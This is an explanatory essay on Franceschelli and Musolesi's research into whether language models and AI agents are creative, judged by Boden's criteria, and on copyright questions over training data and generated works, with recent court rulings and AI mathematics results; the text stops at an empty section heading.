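# Giorgio Franceschelli on machine creativity, copyright and generative AI

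## Franceschelli's work and the definitions of creativity behind it

Giorgio Franceschelli is an Italian computer scientist at the University of Bologna. He works in computational creativity, the study of how creativity relates to artificial systems, mostly with Mirco Musolesi, who holds posts at University College London and Bologna. Throughout their papers, they examine whether a machine that writes or paints is creative and who, if anyone, owns its output.

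Franceschelli worked on copyright first. His CV lists a bachelor's thesis on copyright in AI-generated artworks (2018), which he wrote under Claudia Cevenini in computer law. He followed it with a book on the same subject, *I, Artist* (2019), whose Italian subtitle means "Works of art and artificial intelligence: the curious case of copyright". He turned to machine creativity in his master's thesis, *Generative Deep Learning and Creativity* (2021), which won the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence's prize for the best master's thesis on AI in Italy. Musolesi supervised that thesis and then the doctorate, which Franceschelli received in April 2025. In his doctoral thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Creativity* (2025), Franceschelli asks whether ideas about creativity can improve reinforcement learning, and whether reinforcement learning can make generative models more creative.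 Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does with a numerical reward and making high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Franceschelli wrote nearly all the papers with others. On creativity, he and Musolesi wrote the survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), which a journal published in 2024, then *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) and *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026). On copyright, they wrote *Copyright in Generative Deep Learning* (2022) and, with Cevenini, *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024). They also surveyed reinforcement learning for generative AI. The more technical work includes DeepCreativity (2022), an automatic measure of creativity that they tested on nineteenth-century American poetry, and two methods for choosing a language model's words, Creative Beam Search (2024) and DiffSampling (2025). In 2024 and 2025,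 Franceschelli was the expert for the creativity scale in a project by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, to rate what AI can do. He and Musolesi wrote the creativity chapter of the project's technical report.

His CV of December 2025 lists a research contract ending on 7 January 2026. He seems to have stayed at the University of Bologna, which lists him as a research fellow and teaching tutor in its computer science department. The April 2026 paper on AI agents also gives Bologna as his affiliation.

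### How a language model produces text

Much of the argument about machine creativity turns on a mechanical process that is simple to describe. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. The pieces are called tokens, and a token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Franceschelli and Musolesi write the probability of a whole text of *T* tokens as a product:

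p(x₁ … x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the training texts as probable as possible.

In this invented example, the text so far is "The moon is a silver" and, for simplicity, only four words can follow. The first column of numbers gives the network's predictions. The program that draws the next word can use them unchanged, sharpen them (here by squaring each number and rescaling so that they add up to 1) or flatten them (here by taking square roots and rescaling).

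| Next word | Predicted | Sharpened | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| disc | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| lamp | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| sleeve | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

With the unadjusted predictions, the program draws "sleeve" one time in twenty. Flattening the probabilities makes it more than twice as common, and sharpening them almost eliminates it. Some sampling methods exclude unlikely words altogether. If the program draws "coin", which has a probability of 0.5, and the network then gives a full stop a probability of 0.4, the continuation "coin." has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

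A network with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow requests, so developers train it further on human preferences. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe the usual procedure in three steps. First, developers fine-tune the model on answers that people wrote to sample questions. Next, people rank alternative answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. If people consistently ranked "coin" above "sleeve", the last step would raise the probability of "coin" and lower that of "sleeve". The model would still write by drawing from its next-token probabilities, as it did before the adjustment.

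### Boden's three criteria

Researchers have proposed more than a hundred definitions of creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi build on the one by Margaret Boden (1936–2025), a British philosopher who wrote *The Creative Mind*. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or objects that are "new, surprising, and valuable". She holds that everyone is creative to some degree, and she prefers to ask how creative an idea is, and in which ways, rather than whether it is creative.

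An idea can be new to the person who has it or new in history. Suppose a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is new to her, although Shakespeare had it first. Boden calls the girl's idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, and keeps "historically creative", or H-creative, for ideas that nobody is known to have had before. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative. Historians care mostly about when an idea first appeared, whereas a psychologist wants to know how the girl came up with it, which doesn't depend on whether Shakespeare had it first. Boden adds that the girl would deserve less credit if an adult had been coaxing her towards the comparison and had already mentioned sleep or knitting. The same doubt about credit arises whenever a person writes a detailed prompt for a language model.

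Value is the most loosely defined of the criteria. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) allows it to include what is interesting, useful, beautiful, simple or richly complex. Surprise is easier to define precisely, and Franceschelli gives two ways to calculate it in his thesis. One is surprisal, the negative logarithm of an event's probability, which is higher for less probable events. In the example above, "coin" has 1 bit of surprisal and "sleeve" has about 4.3. The other is Bayesian surprise, the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after the event. The criteria have to be applied together because a random string of letters has very high surprisal but no value.

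### Three forms of creativity

Boden distinguishes three kinds of surprise and matches each to a way of being creative.

Combinational creativity makes unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas. Examples include Kurt Schwitters's collages and Shakespeare's image of sleep as a knitter. The surprise is statistical, as when a 100-to-1 outsider wins a horse race. The combination has value only if there is some intelligible link between the ideas. In Shakespeare's image, the link is that sleep mends a troubled mind as a knitter mends a torn sleeve.

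Exploratory creativity means finding new ideas within an existing style or system of thought, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Examples include a street artist discovering that a familiar sketching style can also capture the hint of a smile, and a poet writing a new sonnet. People have long since made every possible move in noughts and crosses, but they will never exhaust the space of possible sonnets.

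Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that previously inconceivable ideas become possible. Abstract painting did this in art, and non-Euclidean geometry did it in mathematics. Boden's best example is Friedrich von Kekulé's work on benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms, so they could not conceive of benzene as a ring. Kekulé dropped the assumption that the string had to be open, and a whole field of chemistry followed.

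Boden concedes that there is no clear line between exploring and transforming. Even a small rule change makes something newly possible, and someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. This matters for machines because two people who agree on every fact about a program's output can still disagree about whether it transformed anything.

In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest form of creativity for computers, although it is usually ranked lowest, as the most common and least surprising. A program can combine stored concepts endlessly, but recognizing which combinations have a point requires the general knowledge that people gather over a lifetime. One of the best programs of the time, JAPE, drew on a network of more than 30,000 linked word entries and produced riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Language models learn from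 a large share of the web, so a lack of general knowledge is a much smaller obstacle today.

### The survey of generative models

In *Creativity and Machine Learning*, Franceschelli and Musolesi apply these definitions to the main techniques of generative AI. They define a generative model as one that learns to imitate the unknown probability distribution behind a set of examples. Sampling from the learned distribution produces new works. They address the apparent conflict between imitation and creativity by arguing that a good model should imitate the distribution and not the individual works, much as an art student should learn a style without copying paintings. The preprint sorts the techniques into seven classes and assigns forms of creativity to each.

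| Class | How it generates | Form of creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | Compresses examples into a simpler space, then decodes a random point in it | Exploratory |
| Generative adversarial network | One network makes works while another learns to tell them from real ones | Exploratory |
| Sequence prediction model | Predicts each item from the items before it | Combinational, exploratory |
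| Transformer-based model (includes language models) | Predicts in the same way, but takes in much longer contexts | All three |
| Diffusion model | Starts from random noise and removes it step by step | Exploratory |
| Reinforcement learning method | Learns to make works that earn a high reward | All three |
| Input-based method | Adjusts the input to a trained model until the output meets a goal | Exploratory, transformational |

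"All three" is tentative, because Franceschelli and Musolesi write only that transformer-based models might lead to transformational creativity. Their later papers on language models are stricter. They also find that no class of model guarantees novelty or surprise, because standard training rewards outputs that resemble the examples. One remedy they discuss is the Creative Adversarial Network, whose training rewards both images that pass as art and images that depart from known styles.

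The published version, *Creativity and Machine Learning* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2024), adds a test for each form of creativity. A model is combinational if it can produce new and valuable combinations of real data, and exploratory if its works actually differ from the real ones. Transformational creativity occurs "if and only if" the distribution that the works come from diverges in some way from the underlying one, and the paper gives a change of sampling technique as one example. Read literally, this last test is too broad. Flattening the probabilities in the moon example changes the distribution, but the same four words remain possible and no rule of style has changed, so it isn't transformational in the way Kekulé's idea was. The definition works better as a necessary condition, because a model that reproduces the existing distribution exactly cannot transform it.

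Measuring creativity is no easier than defining it. One method in the survey, the Creativity Implication Network, links artworks by similarity and date. A painting scores for novelty if it differs from earlier works and for value if later works resemble it. The newest paintings have no successors, so they can score only for novelty. Moving a painting to an earlier date raises its score, although a work that appears too early may confuse the public.

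Boden distinguished whether computers can appear creative from whether they could ever really be creative. Boden considered the second "not a scientific question" but partly a philosophical worry about meaning and partly a moral and political decision. Franceschelli and Musolesi agree, and the survey considers only what an observer can check.

### Product, process, press and person

The usual objections to machine creativity are that the programmer did the creative part, that the machine is not conscious and has no desires, or that art is communication between human beings. These objections concern the maker, and Boden points out that all of them could stand even if the machine's work were as good as Beethoven's. Franceschelli addresses them using a scheme by Mel Rhodes, who in 1961 sorted the existing definitions of creativity into four perspectives. Franceschelli gives the fullest account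 in his thesis.

*Product* is the finished work, and Boden's three criteria apply to it. *Process* is how the work came about, including motivation, learning and thinking. The psychologist Teresa Amabile breaks it into stages: a person becomes interested in a task, gathers what it requires, produces a possible response and tests it, returning to an earlier stage if it fails.

*Press* is the relation between makers and their surroundings. Here Franceschelli follows the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, in whose account individuals produce variations, a field of critics and fellow artists selects some of them, and a domain preserves the selection for the next generation to learn from. Van Gogh, for example, sold one painting in his lifetime, but the field later came to value the same canvases.

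*Person* covers personality, temperament, habits and values. Franceschelli illustrates this with a school exercise in which two students must rewrite Emily Dickinson's poem about hope by replacing only the word "hope". The students have had the same lessons and follow the same procedure, but they hand in different poems.

In the paper on AI agents, Franceschelli and Musolesi observe that nature produces shells, leaves and landscapes that people find valuable, novel and surprising. A seashell can therefore count as creative when judged as a product, but not when judged by process or person, because nothing wanted to make it, considered alternatives or judged the result. They call creativity functionalist if it depends only on observable features of the output, and ontological if it depends on how and by whom the output was made. A critic could reply that the shell is not creative even in the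 functionalist sense, since Boden defines creativity as an *ability* to come up with things, and an ability has to belong to somebody. That objection has some force against calling the shell "creative", but it doesn't undermine the distinction between the two kinds of creativity.

### Where creativity meets copyright

Copyright law draws a similar distinction. As Franceschelli and Musolesi summarise it in the 2023 paper, the law protects works that show a minimum of originality and reflect their author's personality. Originality is a property of the product, but the second requirement concerns the person, so even a beautiful shell does not meet it.

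The legal test differs from Boden's definition because copyright requires neither value nor surprise, so even a dull poem can qualify. Patent law comes closer to Boden, because an invention must be new, useful and not obvious to a skilled practitioner. Copyright also protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. The first poet to write free verse could have owned the poem but not free verse, so copyright leaves everyone free to use a change of style, the deepest form of creativity in Boden's scheme. A language model's text may well be original enough, but the law still requires a person whose personality it expresses.

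## Whether language models and AI agents are creative

In *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, Franceschelli and Musolesi apply Boden's three criteria to the texts that language models write. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A creative product is valuable, new and surprising.
2. Language models produce valuable texts, judging by the quality of the texts and their effect on society.
3. Training teaches a model to continue a text in a likely way, so its output stays close to what people have already written. Its novelty and surprise are therefore small.
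4. A system that follows learned patterns can still combine familiar ideas, and perhaps explore an existing style.
5. Transformational creativity means breaking those patterns, and current training does not lead a model to do that.

They conclude that language models can be creative in the combinational sense but not in the transformational one. They are less definite about exploratory creativity, which they allow at first but leave out when they sum up.

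The third premise depends on what "new" means. A text can be new because nobody has written it before, or because it differs greatly from other texts of its kind. The first kind of novelty is easy to achieve. Even if a 100-word poem were so predictable that each word had a probability of one half, the chance of drawing that exact poem would be about 1 in 10³⁰. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that models write texts that are new in this sense, possibly even new in history. But they claim that these texts differ little from existing ones by design, except when the model accidentally departs from its usual output or a user writes an unusual prompt. If a model's poem about a mathematical theory surprises a reader, Franceschelli and Musolesi credit the surprise mostly to the person who thought of putting the theory into verse.

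Many people nonetheless find the outputs creative. Franceschelli and Musolesi explain this with a further kind of novelty, "in the eye of the beholder", which they call B-novelty. Readers compare a text with what they know and expect, not with everything the model learned from or everything in the domain. This explains well why a casual user is impressed, but it works less well when the readers are specialists who know the history of their field.

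### Inventing words

If the 2023 argument is right, models should be good at producing new things within the rules and poor at bending them. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025) offer some evidence in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*. They gave 24 students and 24 language models the same eight tasks, four on forming new words and four on metaphor. One task asked for a name for "a person completely relying on chatbots", and another for a fresh way to describe angry small dogs. An automatic scorer that uses GPT-4 rated the answers for originality, detail and how much each participant's answers differed in meaning.

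The models averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the students 0.48. The best model scored 0.64 and the best student 0.56. The models scored clearly higher for originality, but the difference in scores for detail could easily be due to chance. The students did slightly better at finding harsher and milder words for the same thing.

Dinu and her colleagues noticed that the models and students formed words differently. Asked for new words ending in *-ish*, the models mostly attached it to nouns and adjectives, as English normally does. Students also attached it to verbs, producing "scrollish" and "hatish". For the chatbot addict, models offered "botdependent" and "chatreliant", while students offered "zombonoid" and "braindeadman".

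The 2023 argument predicts this, but the evidence is weak. The observation about rules comes from a short manual reading, not a count. The students were not native speakers of English, so some of the broken rules may be mistakes. The scorer is also questionable, because it ranked the student whose answers were least like anyone else's, including "LLMoron" and "barkative", only in the middle of the human group.

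The OECD project for which Franceschelli was the creativity expert assessed AI's creativity more favorably than the 2023 paper did. On its five-level scale, published in 2025, it placed AI at level 3, which is for systems whose valuable outputs depart significantly from their training data.

### From language models to agents

Franceschelli and Musolesi divide the obstacles to a creative process in language models into "easy" and "hard" problems, following the philosopher David Chalmers's division of the problems of consciousness. The easy problems are those that better training or better programs could plausibly solve. For example, a language model in 2023 did not try out and test several responses before answering, and it did not adapt as its field changed. They compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who keeps all his abilities but has to gather the facts about himself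 and his world again each time he wakes up. The hard problem is whether the system intends what it does and is aware of doing it.

Self-evaluation has an easy and a hard version. A program that ranks its own drafts solves the easy one. The hard one requires the program to have some awareness of what it is judging, and Franceschelli and Musolesi hold that a model asked to correct its drafts only predicts the most likely correction.

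By the time of *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026), developers had built language models into agents, programs that run a model in a loop with tools, memory and feedback from their surroundings. At each step the model receives the user's request, the latest observation and a summary of earlier steps. It writes its reasoning and an action, the program carries out the action, and the result goes into the next prompt. A coding agent, for example, can run its code, see which tests fail and try again. Agents can also react to one another's work. Franceschelli and Musolesi find the loop close to Amabile's cycle of producing a response and testing it. They think the loop and the interaction between agents deal with most of the easy problems, but that three gaps remain.

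*Intrinsic motivation* means doing a task because it is interesting in itself. Psychologists have found that people are more creative with problems they discover for themselves, but agents work on problems that someone gives them. This was still true of AI mathematics in autumn 2026. In October, OpenAI released 372 results by an internal model, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that the company had tried it on about 4,000 open problems. Mathematicians had posed these problems, often decades earlier.

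*Continual learning* means that experience changes the system itself, as finishing a painting slightly changes a human artist. An agent can save notes and build new tools, but the model that later uses them has the same weights.

The last gap is *intention*. An agent chooses its next action, but Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that it passively follows a programmed routine and cannot refuse to produce a response. It has no personality of its own to express in the work. They trace all three gaps to a lack of consciousness, and conclude that intelligence may be enough to *do* something creative, but *being* creative also requires sentience.

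Continual learning seems out of place in this list. Franceschelli and Musolesi called it a promising research direction in 2023, and it looks like an engineering problem. A model that updated its weights every night would learn continually, but we would know no more about whether it intends its work.

### Hyperpolation

All three gaps concern ontological creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that agents already have functionalist creativity, which depends on the output alone, but only in its combinational and exploratory forms. To explain what is missing, they borrow a concept from Ord's *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024).

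Suppose a surveyor has measured the height of the ground at several places along a straight road. Estimating the height between two of those places is interpolation, and estimating it further along the road is extrapolation. Estimating the height of a field beside the road is hyperpolation, because the field lies off the line of measurements.

Ord's formal definition uses weighted sums of the known points, a₁x₁ + … + aₖxₖ, in which the weights add to 1. A new point is an interpolation if it equals such a sum with every weight between 0 and 1. It is an extrapolation if it equals such a sum only when at least one weight is outside that range, and a hyperpolation if it equals no such sum.

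Hyperpolation sounds like pure guesswork, but Ord shows that it can work when the larger shape is simpler than the slice. Take the curve

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)).

Because 400 is 20², the curve is also a slice through the surface cos(√(x² + y²)) along a line 20 units from its centre. The surface is a circular ripple, like the one a pebble makes in a pond. Someone who knew only the curve could infer the ripple, because it explains the curve and its formula has no arbitrary-looking 400. The inference is not certain, since infinitely many other surfaces contain the same curve. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning abduction, or inference to the best explanation. An everyday example is finding shards on a tiled floor and concluding that a glass fell.

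Boden describes transformational creativity as altering, adding or dropping dimensions of a conceptual space. Franceschelli and Musolesi therefore hold that it requires hyperpolation, and say that agents only interpolate and extrapolate. They accept that a formula GPT-5.2 derived in theoretical physics was new, but consider it closer to extrapolation because the model found it from a pattern in simpler expressions.

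The analogy is helpful but hard to turn into a test, because whether a point counts as hyperpolation depends on the space and the data. On a plane, for example, any other point can be reached by interpolation or extrapolation from three points that don't lie on one line. To show that a model's text never hyperpolates, one would need to know the dimensions of human writing and which of them the training data leaves out. Franceschelli and Musolesi concede that tests of this kind exist only for small artificial problems and that designing general ones would itself require transformational creativity. They suggest that we may have to wait for agents to invent a new programming paradigm, an unprecedented artistic style, a novel non-Euclidean geometry or "any other paradigm-changing result".

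### Can a model leave the space it learned?

The main argument that agents cannot transform anything is that they pick each action by predicting text, and so stay within the human patterns that the model learned. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that letting agents write their own tools does not help, because the same model writes the tools.

I think this is the weakest premise in the argument, at least if "cannot" is meant strictly. A language model gives every token some probability, so it can produce any text unless the sampling method cuts off the unlikely tokens. The premise has to be that pattern-breaking texts are too *improbable* to matter, and the threshold for that depends on what happens after sampling. If one attempt in a thousand contains a good unconventional idea, and a program can recognise success, then 5,000 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of finding at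 least one. If the chance is 1 in 10³⁰, no feasible number of attempts will be enough.

Reward training changes those odds. Franceschelli and Musolesi allow for this by making an exception for models that fine-tuning has "pushed (directly or indirectly)" to diverge from the human model. But developers now train leading models heavily with rewards for correct answers, and a reward for a correct proof doesn't depend on whether a person would have thought of the steps. This is at least an indirect push, so the exception may cover most of the systems that the paper is about.

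It's not obvious, however, how far reward training takes a model from human habits. It starts from the imitative model and can only reinforce what the model sometimes does already. Training on human preferences has also tended to make outputs less varied, as Franceschelli and Musolesi pointed out in 2023. The best evidence is what reward-trained models have produced.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

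One of the most striking results of autumn 2026 concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem. The input is a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables. Each condition has the form "at least one of these three things holds", and the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies them all. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

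In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it. The model's algorithm takes 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, and for large enough n this exponent is below any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic released its own refutation soon after.

The result is historically new, and it surprised people who know the subject well, so this is not just B-novelty. It is less clear whether the result changed a paradigm. In favour of this, the algorithm removed an assumption that hundreds if not thousands of results relied on, according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. It has also led to new theorems. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, used the algorithms to show that an ordinary computer can imitate an idealised machine that guesses correctly, with less than the expected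 exponential slowdown.

But Brunner and colleagues also show that researchers can keep many of their old proofs, with only a slight loss in the exponent, by replacing ETH with a weaker hypothesis from 1990. This hypothesis rules out algorithms for satisfiability that take 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on inputs of length *L*, for every fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are not fast enough to contradict it. For finding a route that visits every point of a planar network once, for example, the old hypothesis ruled out algorithms that take 2^(o(√n)) steps, and the 1990 one rules out those that take 2^(O(n^(1/2−ε))) steps.

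I also doubt that the result was "previously inconceivable", as Boden's definition requires. Complexity theorists already had the idea of a faster 3-SAT algorithm, because the hypothesis is that none exists, whereas chemists before Kekulé had not thought of a ring-shaped molecule.

The algorithm's practical limits are severe, but they have little bearing on creativity, since non-Euclidean geometry was a transformation in mathematics before anyone had a use for it. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) likewise finds that algorithms of a related design offer no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. The complexity theorist Lance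 Fortnow adds, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result gives nothing new for other hard problems such as the travelling salesman.

Fortnow also reports that two researchers posted simpler versions of the proof within days. This is weak evidence that the method was not far from what specialists already knew, since an original idea, such as the ring structure of benzene, can also be easy to understand once someone has proposed it.

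The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of OpenAI's 372 results, is a better candidate for a new method. Roughly, the conjecture is that for certain systems of equations, it is hard to satisfy even 1% of the equations when 99% can be satisfied together. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it since about 2009, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding solutions so that errors show up in a few checks. She found it unlike the codes her field normally uses and called it "alien craziness". After weeks of study, she described it as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is standard, so the construction may be an ingenious combination of known parts. Even so, her first reaction is hard to reconcile with the premise that a model's work must stay close to what people have already written.

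In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (4 November 2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but he believes that settling P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. Later that month, his co-blogger Bill Gasarch reported in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, on the same blog, that both OpenAI and Anthropic had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. P versus NP remains open, so Fortnow may still be right, but I would not put much weight on such forecasts.

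The refutation of ETH does not seem to pass the paper's test, and it is too early to say whether the Unique Games proof does. Franceschelli and Musolesi's conclusion that agents have not shown transformational creativity is therefore better supported than their claim that the mechanism rules it out.

### Does creativity need intention?

Aaronson mocks critics who, after seeing hundreds of famous problems solved, would still insist that the "true inner sanctum of human creativity hasn't been breached". According to him, the model solved about a tenth of the problems it tried, with around three hours of heavy computing on each. His argument from results is strong against anyone who says that machines only recycle, but it cannot persuade someone who thinks creativity shouldn't be judged by results.

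*Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes the philosopher Berys Gaut's view that novelty and value are not enough for creativity, which also requires intention. Movements of the earth's crust produce diamonds that are valuable and sometimes original, but nobody calls the crust creative. Having beliefs and desires is not enough either. If someone walking through a studio accidentally knocks over some paint and it makes a beautiful picture, that person has not created it, because they did not mean to. On this view, a machine without intentions is not creative, whatever it proves.

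Gaut's examples are convincing, but an agent does not closely resemble either of them. The crust has no goal, and the clumsy visitor did not choose the picture over others. An agent working on a proof produces attempts, checks them against a goal and discards those that fail. Doing this is part of what we mean by acting on purpose. Whether it is enough depends on whether intention also requires consciousness. Franceschelli and Musolesi say that it does, following an argument that a state is intentional only if it could in principle be conscious. Someone who defines intention by how a system pursues its goals could accept that an agent intends its proof without taking a position on whether it feels anything.

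## Copyright in training data, model weights and generated works

Developers copy existing works to train a generative model, whose weights may retain traces of those works and whose outputs have uncertain ownership. Franceschelli and his co-authors have taken a position on each of these issues. They wrote before courts had ruled on most of them, so later judgments are a useful test of their arguments.

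### Training and fair use

Franceschelli and Musolesi write in *Copyright in Generative Deep Learning* (2022) that anyone may train on works that are in the public domain or whose licence allows it. For other works, a developer in the United States has to rely on fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of protected works. Courts decide fair use case by case on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it.

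The argument for fair use relies on the rule that copyright protects expression but not ideas or facts. A program that copies a whole book only to extract information from it arguably takes nothing that the author owns. US courts accepted a version of this argument after Google scanned entire libraries to build a search tool. Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that it extends to generators, which learn from an author's expressive choices and use them to make more works of the same kind. They are less concerned about harm to the market for the original works, because a model trained on a large and varied collection rarely produces anything close enough to a particular work to replace it. A model trained on a few works by a single author is more likely to do so. They conclude that fair use is plausible for generators, but that only the courts can settle the question.

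The weakest part of this analysis is its treatment of the market. When Franceschelli and Musolesi discuss fair use, they don't count competition from generated works that don't resemble the originals. If a publisher generates a thousand passable romances, every romance novelist may lose sales, even though nobody has copied a scene. They recognise this kind of competition later in the same paper, where they warn that free machine-made works could draw clients away from human artists.

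Two federal judges in California disagreed on this point in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). He compared the plaintiffs' fear of competing books to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria also found the use highly transformative, meaning that its purpose was very different from the original's. Meta won on a record with no evidence of market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). But Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren and wrote that a model's capacity to flood the market with competing works could defeat fair use in many other cases.

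Both rulings are narrow. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that each judge decided on the facts of his own case, and that the US Copyright Office had said in May 2025 that some training uses may be fair and others not. Anthropic won on training but still had to answer for the pirated copies. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the resulting $1.5 billion settlement won approval in July 2026.

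The first US appeals court to rule on AI training, however, sided with the copyright holder. Ross Intelligence had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractors wrote the training questions from Westlaw headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors add to each opinion. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2025) departed from his own 2023 ruling and decided most of the case for Thomson Reuters, and the Third Circuit affirmed in September 2026. Ross argued that its users never saw a headnote. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that the court looked beyond the training step to the finished product, which helped people find relevant law as Westlaw did. The court called the use "minimally transformative, at best". It held that "ease is not a justification for copying" when Ross could have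 written its questions from some ten million free court opinions.

Court rulings so far have been nearly the opposite of what the 2022 paper suggested. Franceschelli and Musolesi thought that generative models would be harder to defend than ordinary data mining because they make more use of expression. Yet Anthropic and Meta, which make generative models, won on training, while Ross, whose system did not generate text, lost. Ross's aim of replacing the product it had copied counted against it. The paper also distinguishes uses that encroach on a work's market from uses that don't, and the Ross ruling suggests that this distinction deserves more weight than the one between expressive and non-expressive uses.

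Mills reads the ruling more broadly, to mean that training is never fair use where a market for licences exists or is emerging. That reading goes too far, because the court, in Brinsa's account, saw "no more than an ordinary copyright case" about a direct substitute. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

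None of this is settled. Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*, and the *Kadrey* plaintiffs have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. In New York, OpenAI has asked a judge to rule on fair use without a trial. Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, filed a brief opposing that request, arguing that *Kadrey* and *Bartz* are poor guides and that developers can already buy licences for training data.

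### Copilot and the right to refuse

Franceschelli and Musolesi apply the four fair use factors to GitHub's Copilot, a system that completes and writes computer code. Copilot learned partly from publicly available code, but being publicly available does not put code in the public domain. Copilot's commercial purpose and seemingly expressive use of the code count against fair use, while the code's public availability helps with the second factor. Copilot learned from whole files, though it is debatable whether it used their protected content. The market factor depends on whether Copilot can reproduce existing code without directing the user to the source. If it cannot, they think the use is presumably fair.

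Franceschelli and Musolesi are less comfortable with the ethics. Some programmers publish under the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes software built on the code to release it on the same terms. (The paper wrongly describes such licences as a way to avoid commercial use, which they allow.) Fair use overrides these programmers' wishes because it requires no licence. Franceschelli and Musolesi would rather let authors refuse. They suggest that licences should specify whether others may train on a work, as many already do for commercial use.

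European law already gives authors something like this. The EU has no general fair use doctrine, so a developer needs a specific exception. A directive of 2001 allows temporary copies, but only if they are transient or incidental and have no independent economic significance. Researchers usually keep their data to check their results, so they can hardly rely on it. In 2019 a new directive added two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to which the developer has lawful access:

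- Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions doing scientific research. They may keep the copies as long as the research requires, including to verify results.
- Article 4 covers everyone else, who may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. It does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right.

Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that training a generative model is lawful under these articles. They criticize Article 3 for permitting copying but not sharing, which makes it hard for other scientists to repeat an experiment. They prefer a German rule that lets researchers show the data to a limited circle of colleagues.

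They support the opt-out in Article 4 in principle but find it hard to apply, because a developer has to find out whether the owner of each work in a very large collection has opted out. The directive suggests machine-readable notices for works online, but it does not oblige anyone to build databases that developers could filter. It is also unclear how a developer should check a work acquired before 2019, or a single picture bought separately. They advise developers to monitor what a project stores and for how long, and to read the terms attached to the data.

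The opt-out also gives authors incomplete protection. A photographer can put a notice on her own website but not on copies that other people have posted, and adding a notice after training removes nothing from the weights.

Later events support the practical worry. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had used one of his pictures to compile a dataset for training image generators. The website that displayed the picture prohibited automated copying in its terms of use. The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled for LAION in December 2025, partly because it was not convinced that software could have read a prohibition in ordinary prose when LAION made its copy in 2021. The EU's AI Act now requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs. This requirement supports the paper's view that Article 4 covers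 generative training, and answers one of its questions by making developers responsible for checking for opt-outs.

### Are the weights a copy?

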